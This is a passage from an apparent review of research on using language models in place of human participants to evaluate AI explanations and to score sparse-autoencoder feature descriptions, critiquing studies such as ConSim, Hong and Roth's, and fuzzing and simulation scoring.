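The fall in individual accuracy is less worrying than it looks. Kolluri and colleagues imagine ten men of the same age who see the same material. Five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. A model that always answers 1 is off by 0.8 on average, while a model that draws its answers from the men's true distribution is off by 0.92. The first model therefore gets the better score even though it ignores the disagreement among the men. Training also restored the spread of answers. On the 0-to-1 scale, the standard deviation was 0.192 for humans, 0.154 for GPT-4o and 0.195 for the trained Llama.

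But a model can come close to the human distribution in each condition and still get the treatment effect wrong. The model's typical distance of 0.15 is about 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 7. With the human spread in these data, a treatment effect of 0.2 standard deviations is only 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale, roughly a quarter of that distance. The simulated effect will be right only if the errors in the two conditions nearly cancel. Kolluri and colleagues did not report how accurately the trained models predicted treatment effects, or whether training reduced the exaggeration found in GPT-4.

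The gain was much larger when the model was trained on part of the experiment. Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama on three quarters of the conditions and tested it on the rest. The distance between its answers and people's answers fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063, which was smaller than the distance for resampled human answers. They suggest that models may predict how a treatment changes responses reasonably well but predict people's initial answers less well, and that the other conditions supply this missing baseline.

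The 71% improvement has another possible explanation. Most treatments change answers only a little, so copying the human answers from one condition to another would also come close, even though it amounts to predicting that the treatment had no effect. Kolluri and colleagues did not compare their model with this rule, so the 71% can't yet be taken as a measure of how well the model predicts reactions. When they instead held out a quarter of the outcome questions, which makes copying answers across conditions impossible, the improvement was 49%.

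Interpretability researchers could use the same method with data from their own experiments. A team that had tested six kinds of explanation on people could train a model on the responses and have it predict how people would respond to a seventh. SocSci210 is a less certain basis for such predictions because it covers only Americans answering closed questions, and Kolluri and colleagues did not test the trained models on other populations or on open-ended answers.

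## Language models as readers of explanations

Few studies have had language models read explanations of an AI system and predict what it will do next, and even fewer have compared the models with people.

### A human study repeated with seven models

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared two ways of explaining a decision. A causal explanation gives the reason for the decision, such as "Ann is over the limit because she drank five units". A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed it, such as "If Ann had drunk two units, she would have been under the limit". The cases concerned either a familiar subject, whether a person had drunk too much to drive, or an unfamiliar one, whether an unknown chemical was safe.

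Participants first saw 16 cases with the AI system's decisions and explanations, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then saw 16 new cases without decisions or explanations, predicted the system's decisions, and rated their confidence in each prediction. The prediction task tested what participants had learned from the explanations, which they could no longer see.

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues repeated the first of the four experiments with seven models from 2024 or earlier: GPT-4o mini, Mistral Nemo, Mistral 7B, and two sizes each of Qwen 2 (7B and 72B) and Llama 3 (8B and 70B). The researchers gave each model the cases and had it choose from the same answer options as the human participants. For each of the three tasks, they tested whether familiarity made a difference, whether the type of explanation did, and whether the effect of one depended on the other. This gave nine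 conclusions to compare with the human ones.

Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini did best, matching six of the nine conclusions. Qwen 2 72B matched all three about prediction but only three of the six about helpfulness and confidence. Every model did best on prediction and worst on confidence. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues suggest that a model's answer is its most probable one and doesn't measure how sure the model is. Larger models didn't always do better. The small Llama matched more conclusions than the large one, but the large Qwen matched more than the small one.

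Six out of nine is weak evidence. If each conclusion were a plain yes or no, someone guessing by coin toss would match at least six about 25% of the time, and at least one of seven such people would do so about 87% of the time. This comparison somewhat understates the evidence, because a match also required the averages to be in the right order. The perfect score on prediction is more encouraging than the total, but it comes from only three tests. The statistical tests also made assumptions that GPT-4o mini's answers only partly satisfied, so its six matches are weaker evidence than Qwen's.

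Qwen matched people less closely when the researchers compared average answers directly. Its averages were fairly close on helpfulness, especially for the drivers. They were further off on how often people predicted correctly, especially for the chemicals, and furthest off on confidence. On prediction, Qwen led to the same conclusions as people for the study as a whole, which is the loosest standard of match, but it did not reproduce their accuracy.

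One of two design choices that changed the results was whether the model had memory. In some runs, the prompt kept the model's earlier cases and answers, much as a person would remember them. In others, the model answered each question without that history, apart from 16 worked examples before each prediction. Models with memory behaved less predictably but matched the human conclusions more often overall, which makes sense if the study partly measures learning from case to case.

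The other choice was whether to average several runs into one simulated participant or count each run as a separate participant. Averaging improved the match in 11 of 14 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other three. But the researchers' statistical test divides the variation between conditions by the variation within them. If the variation within conditions comes only from randomness between runs, averaging ten runs cuts it to a tenth and makes the test statistic ten times as large for the same difference. A researcher could therefore make a trivial difference significant by averaging more runs. People don't become more uniform when a study gets longer, so the better match may be partly due to a lucky choice of the number of runs.

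The replication covers one experiment with two similar kinds of explanation, and the models may have seen the original in training. It shows that the idea is worth testing, but researchers can't use it to decide which conclusions from a new study to believe.

Language models may imitate human ratings better if researchers train them on such ratings. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, 206 people rated 30 explanations on eight qualities, such as feasibility and trust. The researchers removed ten unreliable respondents, averaged the remaining ratings and sorted the averages into low, medium and high. Without this training, GPT-4 picked the right category 58% of the time on one set of test questions and 63% on another. Guessing would score 33%. Llama 3 70B reached 85% after training.

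That figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the model had already seen other ratings of the same explanations in training, and people who liked an explanation in one respect tended to like it in others. On explanations it had never seen, the trained model scored 81%. Its accuracy on trust was only 50%, no better than before training. These figures are rough because there were only six unseen explanations, but they suggest that training helps less with judgments of trust, which matter most in studies of reliance on AI.

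### How automated simulatability works

*Automated simulatability* measures an explanation by how well it helps a language model, acting as the simulator, predict another model's outputs.

*ConSim*, from 2025, applies it to explanations of text classifiers, models that sort texts into categories. One classifier reads short biographies and picks the person's occupation. An explanation of this classifier consists of *concepts*, which are directions in its internal activations found by a mathematical procedure. Each concept comes with the five words that activate it most and, for each occupation, a sign showing whether the concept counts for or against it.

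One of *ConSim*'s prompts lists two concepts that count toward "dentist". The words for the first are "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", which are easy to guess. The words for the second are "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". Apparently the classifier leans toward "dentist" when a biography mentions Indian names or places. A reader who knew only what dentists do would not guess this, but would need to know it to predict some of the classifier's mistakes.

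The experiment goes like this:

1. Describe the task to the simulator and list the possible occupations. In some conditions, add the concepts that matter for each occupation.
2. Show it 20 biographies with the classifier's predictions. In some conditions, add the concepts that contributed to each prediction.
3. Give it 20 new biographies, without predictions or explanations, and have it predict what the classifier will answer.
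4. Score the share of answers that match the classifier's.
5. Repeat without any explanation, and with explanations from other methods, to see which method raises the score most.

The classifier is right on half of the 40 biographies and wrong on the other half. Without this balance, a simulator could score well just by classifying the biographies correctly, because a good classifier is usually right.

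The main simulator, GPT-4o mini, worked through more than 23,000 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and prompt for about seven dollars. Two Gemini 1.5 models, tested on a smaller selection, ranked the methods in much the same order. Non-negative matrix factorization, an older technique that breaks activations into parts that add together and never cancel, came first. Sparse autoencoders also did well. On the full set of tests, two other standard techniques did worse than no explanation. The agreement among the three simulators suggests that the ranking is stable, but all three could share a fault that people don't have.

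### Two ways around the explanation

In the original results, explanations made no detectable difference to the simulator's score when it saw the real names of the occupations. *ConSim* suggests that GPT-4o mini was solving the classification task itself instead of using the explanations.

In September 2026 Poché, the lead author of *ConSim*, and a largely new team studied this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used four open models as simulators: Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. Besides concepts, they tested *attributions*, which show how much each word contributed to a prediction, and *rationales*, short written justifications. The broad ranking of concept methods held up.

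In the most revealing condition, the simulators got only the task description and the category names, with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behavior. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

Let *c* be the share of the classifier's correct answers that the simulator matches, and *w* the share of its wrong answers. Because the test is half and half,

score = ½*c* + ½*w*.

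A simulator that always gives the correct label has *c* = 1 and *w* = 0, so it scores 0.5. Since *c* cannot exceed 1, a score of 0.7 requires *w* to be at least 0.4. The simulators must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. If they matched only 90% of its correct answers, they must have matched half of its mistakes.

This is probably because language models and classifiers make mistakes on the same texts. If a biography describes a surgeon who mostly teaches, both may well answer "professor". These shared mistakes have nothing to do with the quality of an explanation.

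On a dataset of film reviews, the simulators went wrong in the opposite way. They were supposed to imitate the classifier, but they nearly always labeled reviews correctly as positive or negative. Because the classifier was less accurate, they matched it only 45% to 53% of the time.

Adding explanations changed little in either case. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi, concepts typically raised the score by one to three percentage points, and rationales did not reliably raise it. Llama did worse with every kind of explanation than with none. A simulator gave the same answer 77% to 90% of the time across the different prompts, with and without explanations.

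The content of an explanation could make little difference to simulators' scores. For a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, explanations from a sparse autoencoder linked "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Those from a weaker method included only a concept that counted against "dentist", with words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor". Simulators given either method's explanations had the same average score, 0.712.

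As a remedy, the researchers instructed the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when the simulator would otherwise disagree, but scores generally fell.

*ConSim* used a cleverer remedy and hid the class names, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", "dentist" with "Class_1", and so on. A simulator can still recognize that a biography describes a dentist, but it has to infer which class to answer from the examples and explanations. With the names hidden, explanations clearly raised scores.

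Hiding the names created a second shortcut. An explanation that links Class_1 with "teeth" and "dental" reveals that Class_1 means "dentist", so the simulator can go back to classifying biographies by itself. Its score then rises even if it has learned nothing about how the classifier decides.

To find out how much this could matter, the 2026 team built a deliberately useless explanation as a baseline. Its only concept for each class is the name of the class, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. When the class names were hidden, this baseline beat every real method. It scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than sparse autoencoders, the best real method. Sparse autoencoders therefore scored about 0.116 higher than no explanation, and revealing the names to the simulator could account for all of that gain. When the real names were visible, the baseline added 0.002, as expected.

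Disguising the words in the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any good description of what a classifier looks for in dentists will bring dentists to mind.

Human readers could also take both shortcuts. Someone who reads a biography that repeatedly mentions root canals will guess "dentist" without consulting an explanation, and someone who is told what Class_0 stands for will do better than someone who has to work it out. The same experiment with people would therefore need the same fixes, though nobody knows how much people would rely on the shortcuts. *ConSim* acknowledges that there is no proof people would rank the methods as its simulators did. Its main evidence that models resemble human readers is the replication that matched six of nine conclusions.

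The 2026 team recommends testing mostly on the classifier's mistakes. If mistakes made up four fifths of the test, a simulator that always gave the correct label would score only 0.2. The team also recommends including the useless explanation, distrusting any method that can't beat it, and using tasks that a simulator can't solve from general knowledge. The clearest gains came on sets of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators had more to learn from the explanations.

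None of the four simulators had more than 15 billion parameters or reasoned before answering. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. They may be better at imitating a flawed classifier when told to, but they are also better at solving the task unaided, so it is hard to say which way their results would differ.

### Predicting answers to follow-up questions

Shortcuts of this kind are less of a problem if the reader must apply the explanation to a new question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) developed such a test for language models' explanations of their own answers in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said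 it was not.

*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation lets a reader predict answers to such follow-up questions. ("Counterfactual" here refers to the changed question, whereas in Celar and Byrne's study it described the explanation itself.) Chen and colleagues had language models write the follow-ups. Readers inferred the model's answer to each or declared that the explanation didn't settle it. The *precision* of an explanation is then

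precision = (follow-ups where the reader's inference matches the model's answer) / (follow-ups the explanation settles).

On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and GPT-3.5's had about 77%. As a check, the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so human readers using this method could easily tell sound explanations from bogus ones.

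The study also included an early comparison of human and model simulators. It measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is how often two readers agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree 75% of the time and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.5.

| Task being explained | Two people | GPT-3.5 and a person | GPT-4 and a person |
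|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes-or-no questions | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Choosing the reply people preferred | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other. Chen and colleagues therefore used it in place of people for the second task, but kept human readers for the first. People agreed little with each other on the second task, so GPT-4 could match that level without agreeing with them much.

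The human readers in this comparison also differed from ordinary users. They had passed an exam by answering at least nine of eleven questions correctly, and they could discuss difficulties with the researchers. They were told to judge whether the explanation logically implied an answer. In the terms used earlier, they were instruments. GPT-4 could replace them fairly well at applying a rule of logic, but this doesn't show that it reads explanations as an untrained person would.

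Chen and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.012) between an explanation's precision and how plausible people considered it, while different people's plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388. A stand-in that perfectly reproduced human plausibility ratings could therefore still be useless for identifying which explanations help people predict a model.

### Twenty-eight people and two models

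*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) adds a condition without explanations, which makes it possible to measure what an explanation contributes. Readers saw a yes-or-no question, a model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. They then predicted again with the model's explanation in view.

There were seven kinds of follow-ups. Language models wrote three kinds freely. The other four made a controlled change, such as replacing a word, turning "all" into "some", adding a relevant fact, or altering the situation. For example, one original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. In the follow-up, the situation was altered so that someone had first modified the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

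The two model readers were gpt-3.5-turbo and the stronger gpt-4.1. Averaged over three explained models, explanations raised gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy by 30 percentage points when the explained model reasoned step by step before answering, and by 32 points when it justified its answer afterward. In these two cases, gpt-4.1 gained 15 and 16 points, respectively.

The 28 human volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they read GPT-4's explanations. If the roughly 700 answers given with explanations were independent, chance alone would typically shift the result by 2.6 percentage points or more, so the gain of 2 percentage points is indistinguishable from zero.

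People's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. This is probably the study's most important finding for anyone designing explanations, because it suggests that the explanations made people surer without making them noticeably better informed. A researcher who had relied on either model would have reported a large improvement in understanding.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. The models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose yes or no. An explanation that led a model to attempt more questions would therefore raise the model's score even if its guesses became no more accurate. The table shows how much this matters for one set of questions, in which GPT-4 wrote the follow-ups and explained its reasoning step by step.

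| | gpt-3.5-turbo | gpt-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted, without and with explanation | 57% → 91% | 77% → 92% |
| Correct among those attempted | 84% → 88% | 86% → 88% |
| Correct overall, counting no guess as wrong | 48% → 81% | 66% → 81% |
| Gain as scored | 33 points | 15 points |
| Gain if a coin toss replaced each missing guess | 16 points | 7 points |

Replacing missing guesses with coin tosses halves both gains, but they are still well above the human gain, which was from 46% to 47% on follow-ups written by GPT-4. Correcting the overall averages would be unreliable because some other rows of the published results list more correct answers than attempts.

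The procedure may also have put the human readers at a disadvantage, because they guessed before they saw the explanation and some may have been reluctant to change their guess. The models had no earlier guess to change if each prompt started afresh.

Even so, the models were poor substitutes for people on individual questions. The weaker model made the same prediction as people about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, and the stronger one averaged about 57%. A coin toss would agree 50% of the time. If yes and no were equally common, 60% agreement would be a kappa of 0.2, compared with 0.486 between GPT-4 and Chen and colleagues' trained readers. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models, but it fits the idea that models resemble people who apply a logical rule more than they resemble people who guess.

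The volunteers' written reasons help explain why they gained so little. They did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the follow-up. When the follow-up barely differed from the original question, many had already guessed correctly. When it changed a condition the explanation didn't mention, they were stuck. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct guess. One volunteer wrongly predicted that the model would judge police officers to be in danger, because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

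### A reader with too much knowledge

An explanation's value is how much it improves a reader's predictions, so a reader who already predicts well has little to gain. Hong and Roth's two model readers are an example. On the follow-ups that added a relevant fact, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy from 60% to 82%, but the stronger model's only from 82% to 83%.

A simple model makes the general point. Suppose a reader can already work out a fraction *k* of the answers to yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest at random. An explanation then reveals the answer to a fraction *t* of the questions the reader could not work out. The gain in accuracy is

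gain = (1 − *k*) × *t* / 2.

The formula divides by two because random guesses were already right half the time. If the explanation reveals half of the missing answers (*t* = 0.5), a novice with *k* = 0.2 gains 20 percentage points, while a stand-in with *k* = 0.8 gains only five. Someone who tested the explanation on the stand-in would conclude that it barely helps.

Experiments like *ConSim* could underestimate how much an explanation helps people. A language model can sort medical notes by diagnosis before it sees any explanation of a medical classifier, but most patients can't. If the explanation is for patients, a test on the model may show no benefit even when the explanation would help them a good deal.

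Yet people in Hong and Roth's study gained less than either model, although this argument implies that they should have gained more. They had plenty to learn, since 61% correct corresponds to a *k* of only about 0.23. Their two-point gain implies that *t* was about 0.05, so they learned only about one in twenty of the answers they didn't know from the explanations. As in the survey experiments, people may have focused on the wrong detail, or skimmed where the models read every word.

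A stand-in's extra knowledge can therefore make an explanation look less useful than it would be to the intended reader, while its more thorough reading can make the explanation look more useful. The two errors might cancel for one type of explanation and not for another, in which case the study would rank the types incorrectly by usefulness.

A weak model is not much like a novice, even though it has more to learn from an explanation than a strong model does. Of the two models Hong and Roth tested, gpt-3.5-turbo agreed with people slightly more often but overstated their gain by far more. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the four simulators in the 2026 replication of *ConSim*, did worse when given explanations. Researchers can at least check how much a model already knows by giving it and people the same questions without explanations and comparing their scores.

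## Language models as scorers of feature descriptions

The case for replacing people with language models is stronger for checking feature descriptions than for surveys or studies of how people read explanations. People who check feature descriptions are there mainly to measure how good the descriptions are, and their answers can be scored against recorded activations.

Researchers already mostly use language models instead of people to score feature descriptions. An *automated interpretability score* measures how well a language model, given a feature description, can tell where the feature is active. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included such a score in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, and released more than 200 autoencoders for comparison.

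### One feature, four procedures

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The method of Paulo and colleagues would describe and score it roughly like this:

1. Run the model on about ten million words or pieces of words, and record where the feature is active.
2. Choose 40 short snippets in which it is active, and mark the active words.
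3. Have one language model, the *explainer*, describe what the marked words have in common.
4. Give the description and some other snippets to a second model, the *scorer*, and test how well it predicts where the feature is active.

The explainer might write the correct description, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", or one that is too broad ("the word 'stop'") or too narrow ("'stop' after 'don't'"). A good score should be highest for the correct description.

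In *simulation*, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, the scorer predicts the feature's activation on every word, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations,

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²],

where *a* is the real activation on a word, *p* is the prediction, *ā* and *p̄* are their averages, and the sums cover every word in the test texts. A perfect simulation scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

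Suppose the two test texts are "Please don't stop singing now" and "Most trains stop at midnight". The feature's activation is 10 on the first "stop" and 0 on the other nine words. A scorer given the description "the word 'stop'" predicts 10 on both stops, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.67. If a text without the word "stop" replaces the second text, the correlation rises to 1. Simulation usually uses the texts with the highest activations, sometimes mixed with random ones, and a random text rarely contains "stop". Descriptions that are too broad therefore tend to score higher than they should.

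In *detection*, the scorer reads a whole snippet and says whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In *fuzzing*, some words in the snippet are marked, and the scorer says whether they match the description. The two methods catch different mistakes. The description "People urging each other to carry on" might do well in detection, because it picks out the right kind of text, but badly in fuzzing, because it doesn't identify the word the feature is active on.

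Paulo and colleagues developed detection and fuzzing partly to save money. They estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B, on 100 snippets each, would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

*Intruder detection* doesn't use a description. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show the scorer five snippets, four of which activate the feature. For the example feature, those four would have "stop" highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, might be "The council meets on Thursdays", with a random word highlighted. The scorer has to pick out the intruder, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. Because there is no description, the score measures how recognizable the feature's pattern is, and a bad explainer can't lower it.

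### How closely models agree with people

Intruder detection has produced some of the closest agreement between people and models in this field. Paulo and Belrose served as the human subjects themselves, scoring 56 features from SmolLM2, a very small language model. They saw 10 to 20 sets of snippets for most features and found the intruder 65% of the time. In the conference version, Paulo and Belrose (2026) increased the number of human-scored features to 105. The table shows how each scorer's accuracy on the features correlated with human accuracy.

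| Scorer | 56 features (2025) | 105 features (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.52 |

Even a perfect stand-in's scores would not correlate perfectly with the human scores, because with 15 sets of snippets and a true accuracy of 65%, chance typically moves a feature's human score by about 12 percentage points. On 40 features, with only three to five sets each, the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated with one rater's at 0.86 and with the other's at 0.69, so on this task it was nearly interchangeable with a human rater. All five scorers are old as of late 2026, and since the weakest did worst, newer ones may well do better.

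The raters also designed the test. That would be a serious weakness in a study of how the public reads explanations, but it matters less when the raters only have to recognize a pattern. A more practical problem is that people found most features easier to recognize than Claude did, so a researcher could trust Claude's ranking of the features but would underestimate how many a person could make sense of.

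Agreement is weaker when people rate descriptions. Paulo and colleagues studied 81 descriptions and found that people's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. People rated how well a description fitted a snippet, while the models made predictions from the description, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the difference in tasks.

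In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave a model judge a formal test based on what a feature makes a model write. When they amplified a feature described as being about gaming, for example, the model continued "We" with a sentence about a group of players looking for new friends to play with. The judge, GPT-4o mini, saw a feature's description and three sets of texts, one produced by amplifying that feature and the other two by amplifying random features. It had to choose the set that matched the description.

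Three graduate students did the same task for 100 features. GPT-4o mini did at least as well as each student by the alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues, after allowing for the students' higher cost (*p* = 0.03). Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the model outperformed the students. This is good evidence for using GPT-4o mini as the judge on this task, but it doesn't cover detection, fuzzing or simulation.

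In a separate study, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 features, generated by three methods. Their ratings mostly agreed with the automated results, but were lower for one method's descriptions of what features make a model write. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that people have trouble noticing subtle changes across many texts. This is probably right, since GPT-4o mini had done better than students when there was a correct answer. But if researchers always attribute disagreements between people and models to human error, comparing the two can never show that the model is wrong.

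### Descriptions that people would also accept

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes human studies that show raters only the inputs with the highest activations, because such studies can't reveal whether other inputs that match the description also activate the neuron. For example, a rater who sees only snippets containing "don't stop" and "won't stop" has no reason to reject the description "the word 'stop'". Replacing a language model with a human rater wouldn't fix this. Either would have a reason to reject the description if the snippets also included "Most trains stop at midnight", marked as not activating the neuron.

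*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL more strictly. It treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates. It also tested whether the neurons affected how GPT-2 XL handled the concepts in their descriptions, and found little or no effect. Raters could not have discovered this second problem by reading snippets, because detecting it requires changing the neurons' activations.

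A high score is only a weak sign that features will be useful for changing a model's behavior. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders and compared their automated interpretability scores with how well their features could steer a model's writing. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the higher-scoring of two autoencoders was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The relationship disappeared once the researchers selected the features that steered best.

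### Good scores for an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to copies whose trained parameters they had replaced with random numbers. The randomized copies had learned nothing and couldn't write a sentence. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on both sets of models, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

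For the largest model, the scores from the trained and randomized versions overlapped. They differed more for small models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control condition, in which the researchers gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so the same word produced a different input each time.

Even a random network usually responds to "stop" in one consistent way and to "trains" in another, so an autoencoder can find a feature for each word, which helps explain the result. Heap and colleagues found that features from randomized models tended to be active on one word or a few. In trained models, features in later layers were less tied to particular words, but in randomized models, features did not become more complex in later layers.

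The scorer made no mistake here. If a feature in a random network is active on "stop", then "the word 'stop'" is an accurate description, and a human rater would also give it full marks. A researcher would be wrong, however, to treat a high average score as evidence that the autoencoder had found something the model had learned. Someone who read a hundred of the descriptions in a row would probably notice that nearly all of them named single words, but raters who score one description at a time have no reason to mention it. Scoring features from a randomized model as well is a more dependable safeguard and needs no human raters.

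### Scores that change with the settings

To compare two autoencoders by their scores, a researcher has to choose a collection of texts, draw random snippets from it, and choose an explainer and a wording for each description. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied these choices one at a time for about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For every scoring method they tried, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did. With simulation scoring on Pythia, the random draw of snippets accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

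They measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation*,

ICC = *B* / (*B* + *W*),

where *B* is the variance between features and *W* is the variance in one feature's scores when a setting changes. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores, and a value near 0 means that the differences between features are mostly noise. When only the draw changed, the estimates ranged from −0.08 to 0.35 across the scoring methods and models. (Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance.) The ten highest-scoring features in one draw generally had little more in common with the ten highest in another than two random lists would. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average.

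A low ICC can also arise when features differ little, which makes *B* small, even if each feature's scores are stable. Some variation between text collections is expected, since a feature for computer code should score badly on Wikipedia, but scores were unstable even between two collections of general web text. Averages over many features were more stable. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. The instability is therefore a bigger problem for choosing individual features to study than for comparing averages, although the differences between types of autoencoder were also small and often reversed between scoring methods.

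Scores from human raters would also contain noise from the random draw of snippets, and the noise would be harder to detect. A second draw costs a few dollars with a model but doubles the work in a human study, so most human studies would stop at one. Reading the descriptions wouldn't help much either, since their wording stayed similar even when their scores changed a great deal.

When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, simulation and detection scores changed little (ICC between 0.82 and 0.93), but fuzzing scores changed a lot (0.24 and 0.27). A careful person should give the same answers whether the description is "'stop' after 'don't'" or "'don't' followed by 'stop'". If people do give the same answers, the scorer is at fault for the change in fuzzing scores. The study doesn't show whether this is so, because it used no human raters and only one scorer, Gemini Flash.

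Their results also make it hard to choose between fuzzing and detection. Fuzzing agreed best with people in the study by Paulo and colleagues. In the 105-feature study by Paulo and Belrose, human accuracy at finding intruders correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores. Yet van der Ben and colleagues consider fuzzing the least reliable of their four methods and detection the most stable. Stability alone is a poor reason to prefer detection, because a score can consistently measure the wrong thing. But fuzzing's agreement with people may not carry over to other settings.

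### Answers hidden in the test items

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well one could do at fuzzing without reading the description. The data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores feature descriptions and their scores. The main sample was 500 features from GPT-2 small, with 1,001 scoring runs by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run has 20 snippets in which the feature is active and five in which it is not. Because a scorer could get 80% by always answering "yes", Chen used

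balanced accuracy = ½ (share of active snippets accepted + share of inactive snippets rejected),

which gives that strategy only 0.5.

The weakness is in how the software marks words. In an active snippet, it marks words with at least 30% of the snippet's peak activation. In every inactive snippet, it marks the same number of words, which is the average number with any activation in the active snippets, rounded up. Suppose the example feature is strongly active on "stop" and faintly active on the "don't" or "won't" before it. Each active snippet then has two active words but only one mark, while each inactive snippet gets two marks. Anyone who counts the marks can answer every question correctly without knowing what the feature is. Chen found a real feature with this pattern, and counting marks gave the right answer for all 25 of its snippets.

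Over the 1,001 runs, inactive snippets had 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9. Counting marks gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the two language models that had read the descriptions. The counting rule had an advantage because Chen supplied the number of marks on the inactive snippets. A version without this information rejected the snippets with the most marks in each run. It reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of runs from a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, the results were too uncertain to show whether this version was more accurate than the language models.

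The scorers may not have been counting the marks, however. Chen rebuilt the snippets so that the marks gave nothing away, which reduced the counting rule to chance. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.861 on the original snippets, and its score changed by only 0.001 on the new ones. Chen also did not show that any published ranking was wrong. Chen could rescore only one pair of autoencoders with a published difference in fuzzing scores. That difference was 0.03, and removing the cue changed it by 0.004, but other rankings could still be affected. It is safer to conclude that a fuzzing score of 0.84 on the original snippets is, by itself, weak evidence of how good a description is.

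Chen tested no human raters, but comparing people's scores with a model's would probably not have revealed the problem. People who read the descriptions conscientiously would do well, as the models did, and people who noticed the pattern in the marks might use it to do even better. Either way, agreement between people and models would look reassuring. The best chance of finding the problem would be a rater complaining that the wrong answers always had more marks, which a researcher is more likely to hear from a person than from a model asked only for a yes or a no.

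Simulation has a similar problem on Neuronpedia, which cuts most of its GPT-2 snippets so that the word with the highest activation falls exactly in the middle. On a sample of about 50 features, predicting activity only on the middle word gave an average correlation of 0.720 with the real activations. Predictions by Llama 3.1 8B, which was given the descriptions, had an average correlation of only 0.386.

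Chen then cut new snippets at random points, so that the middle word was no longer special, and gave Llama either the right description or one belonging to another feature. The average correlation was 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with the wrong ones. The model was evidently using the descriptions, though not very well. Swapping descriptions takes little work, and it tests whether the score depends on the description at all, which agreement with human raters can't show.

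## Language models as judges in debate experiments

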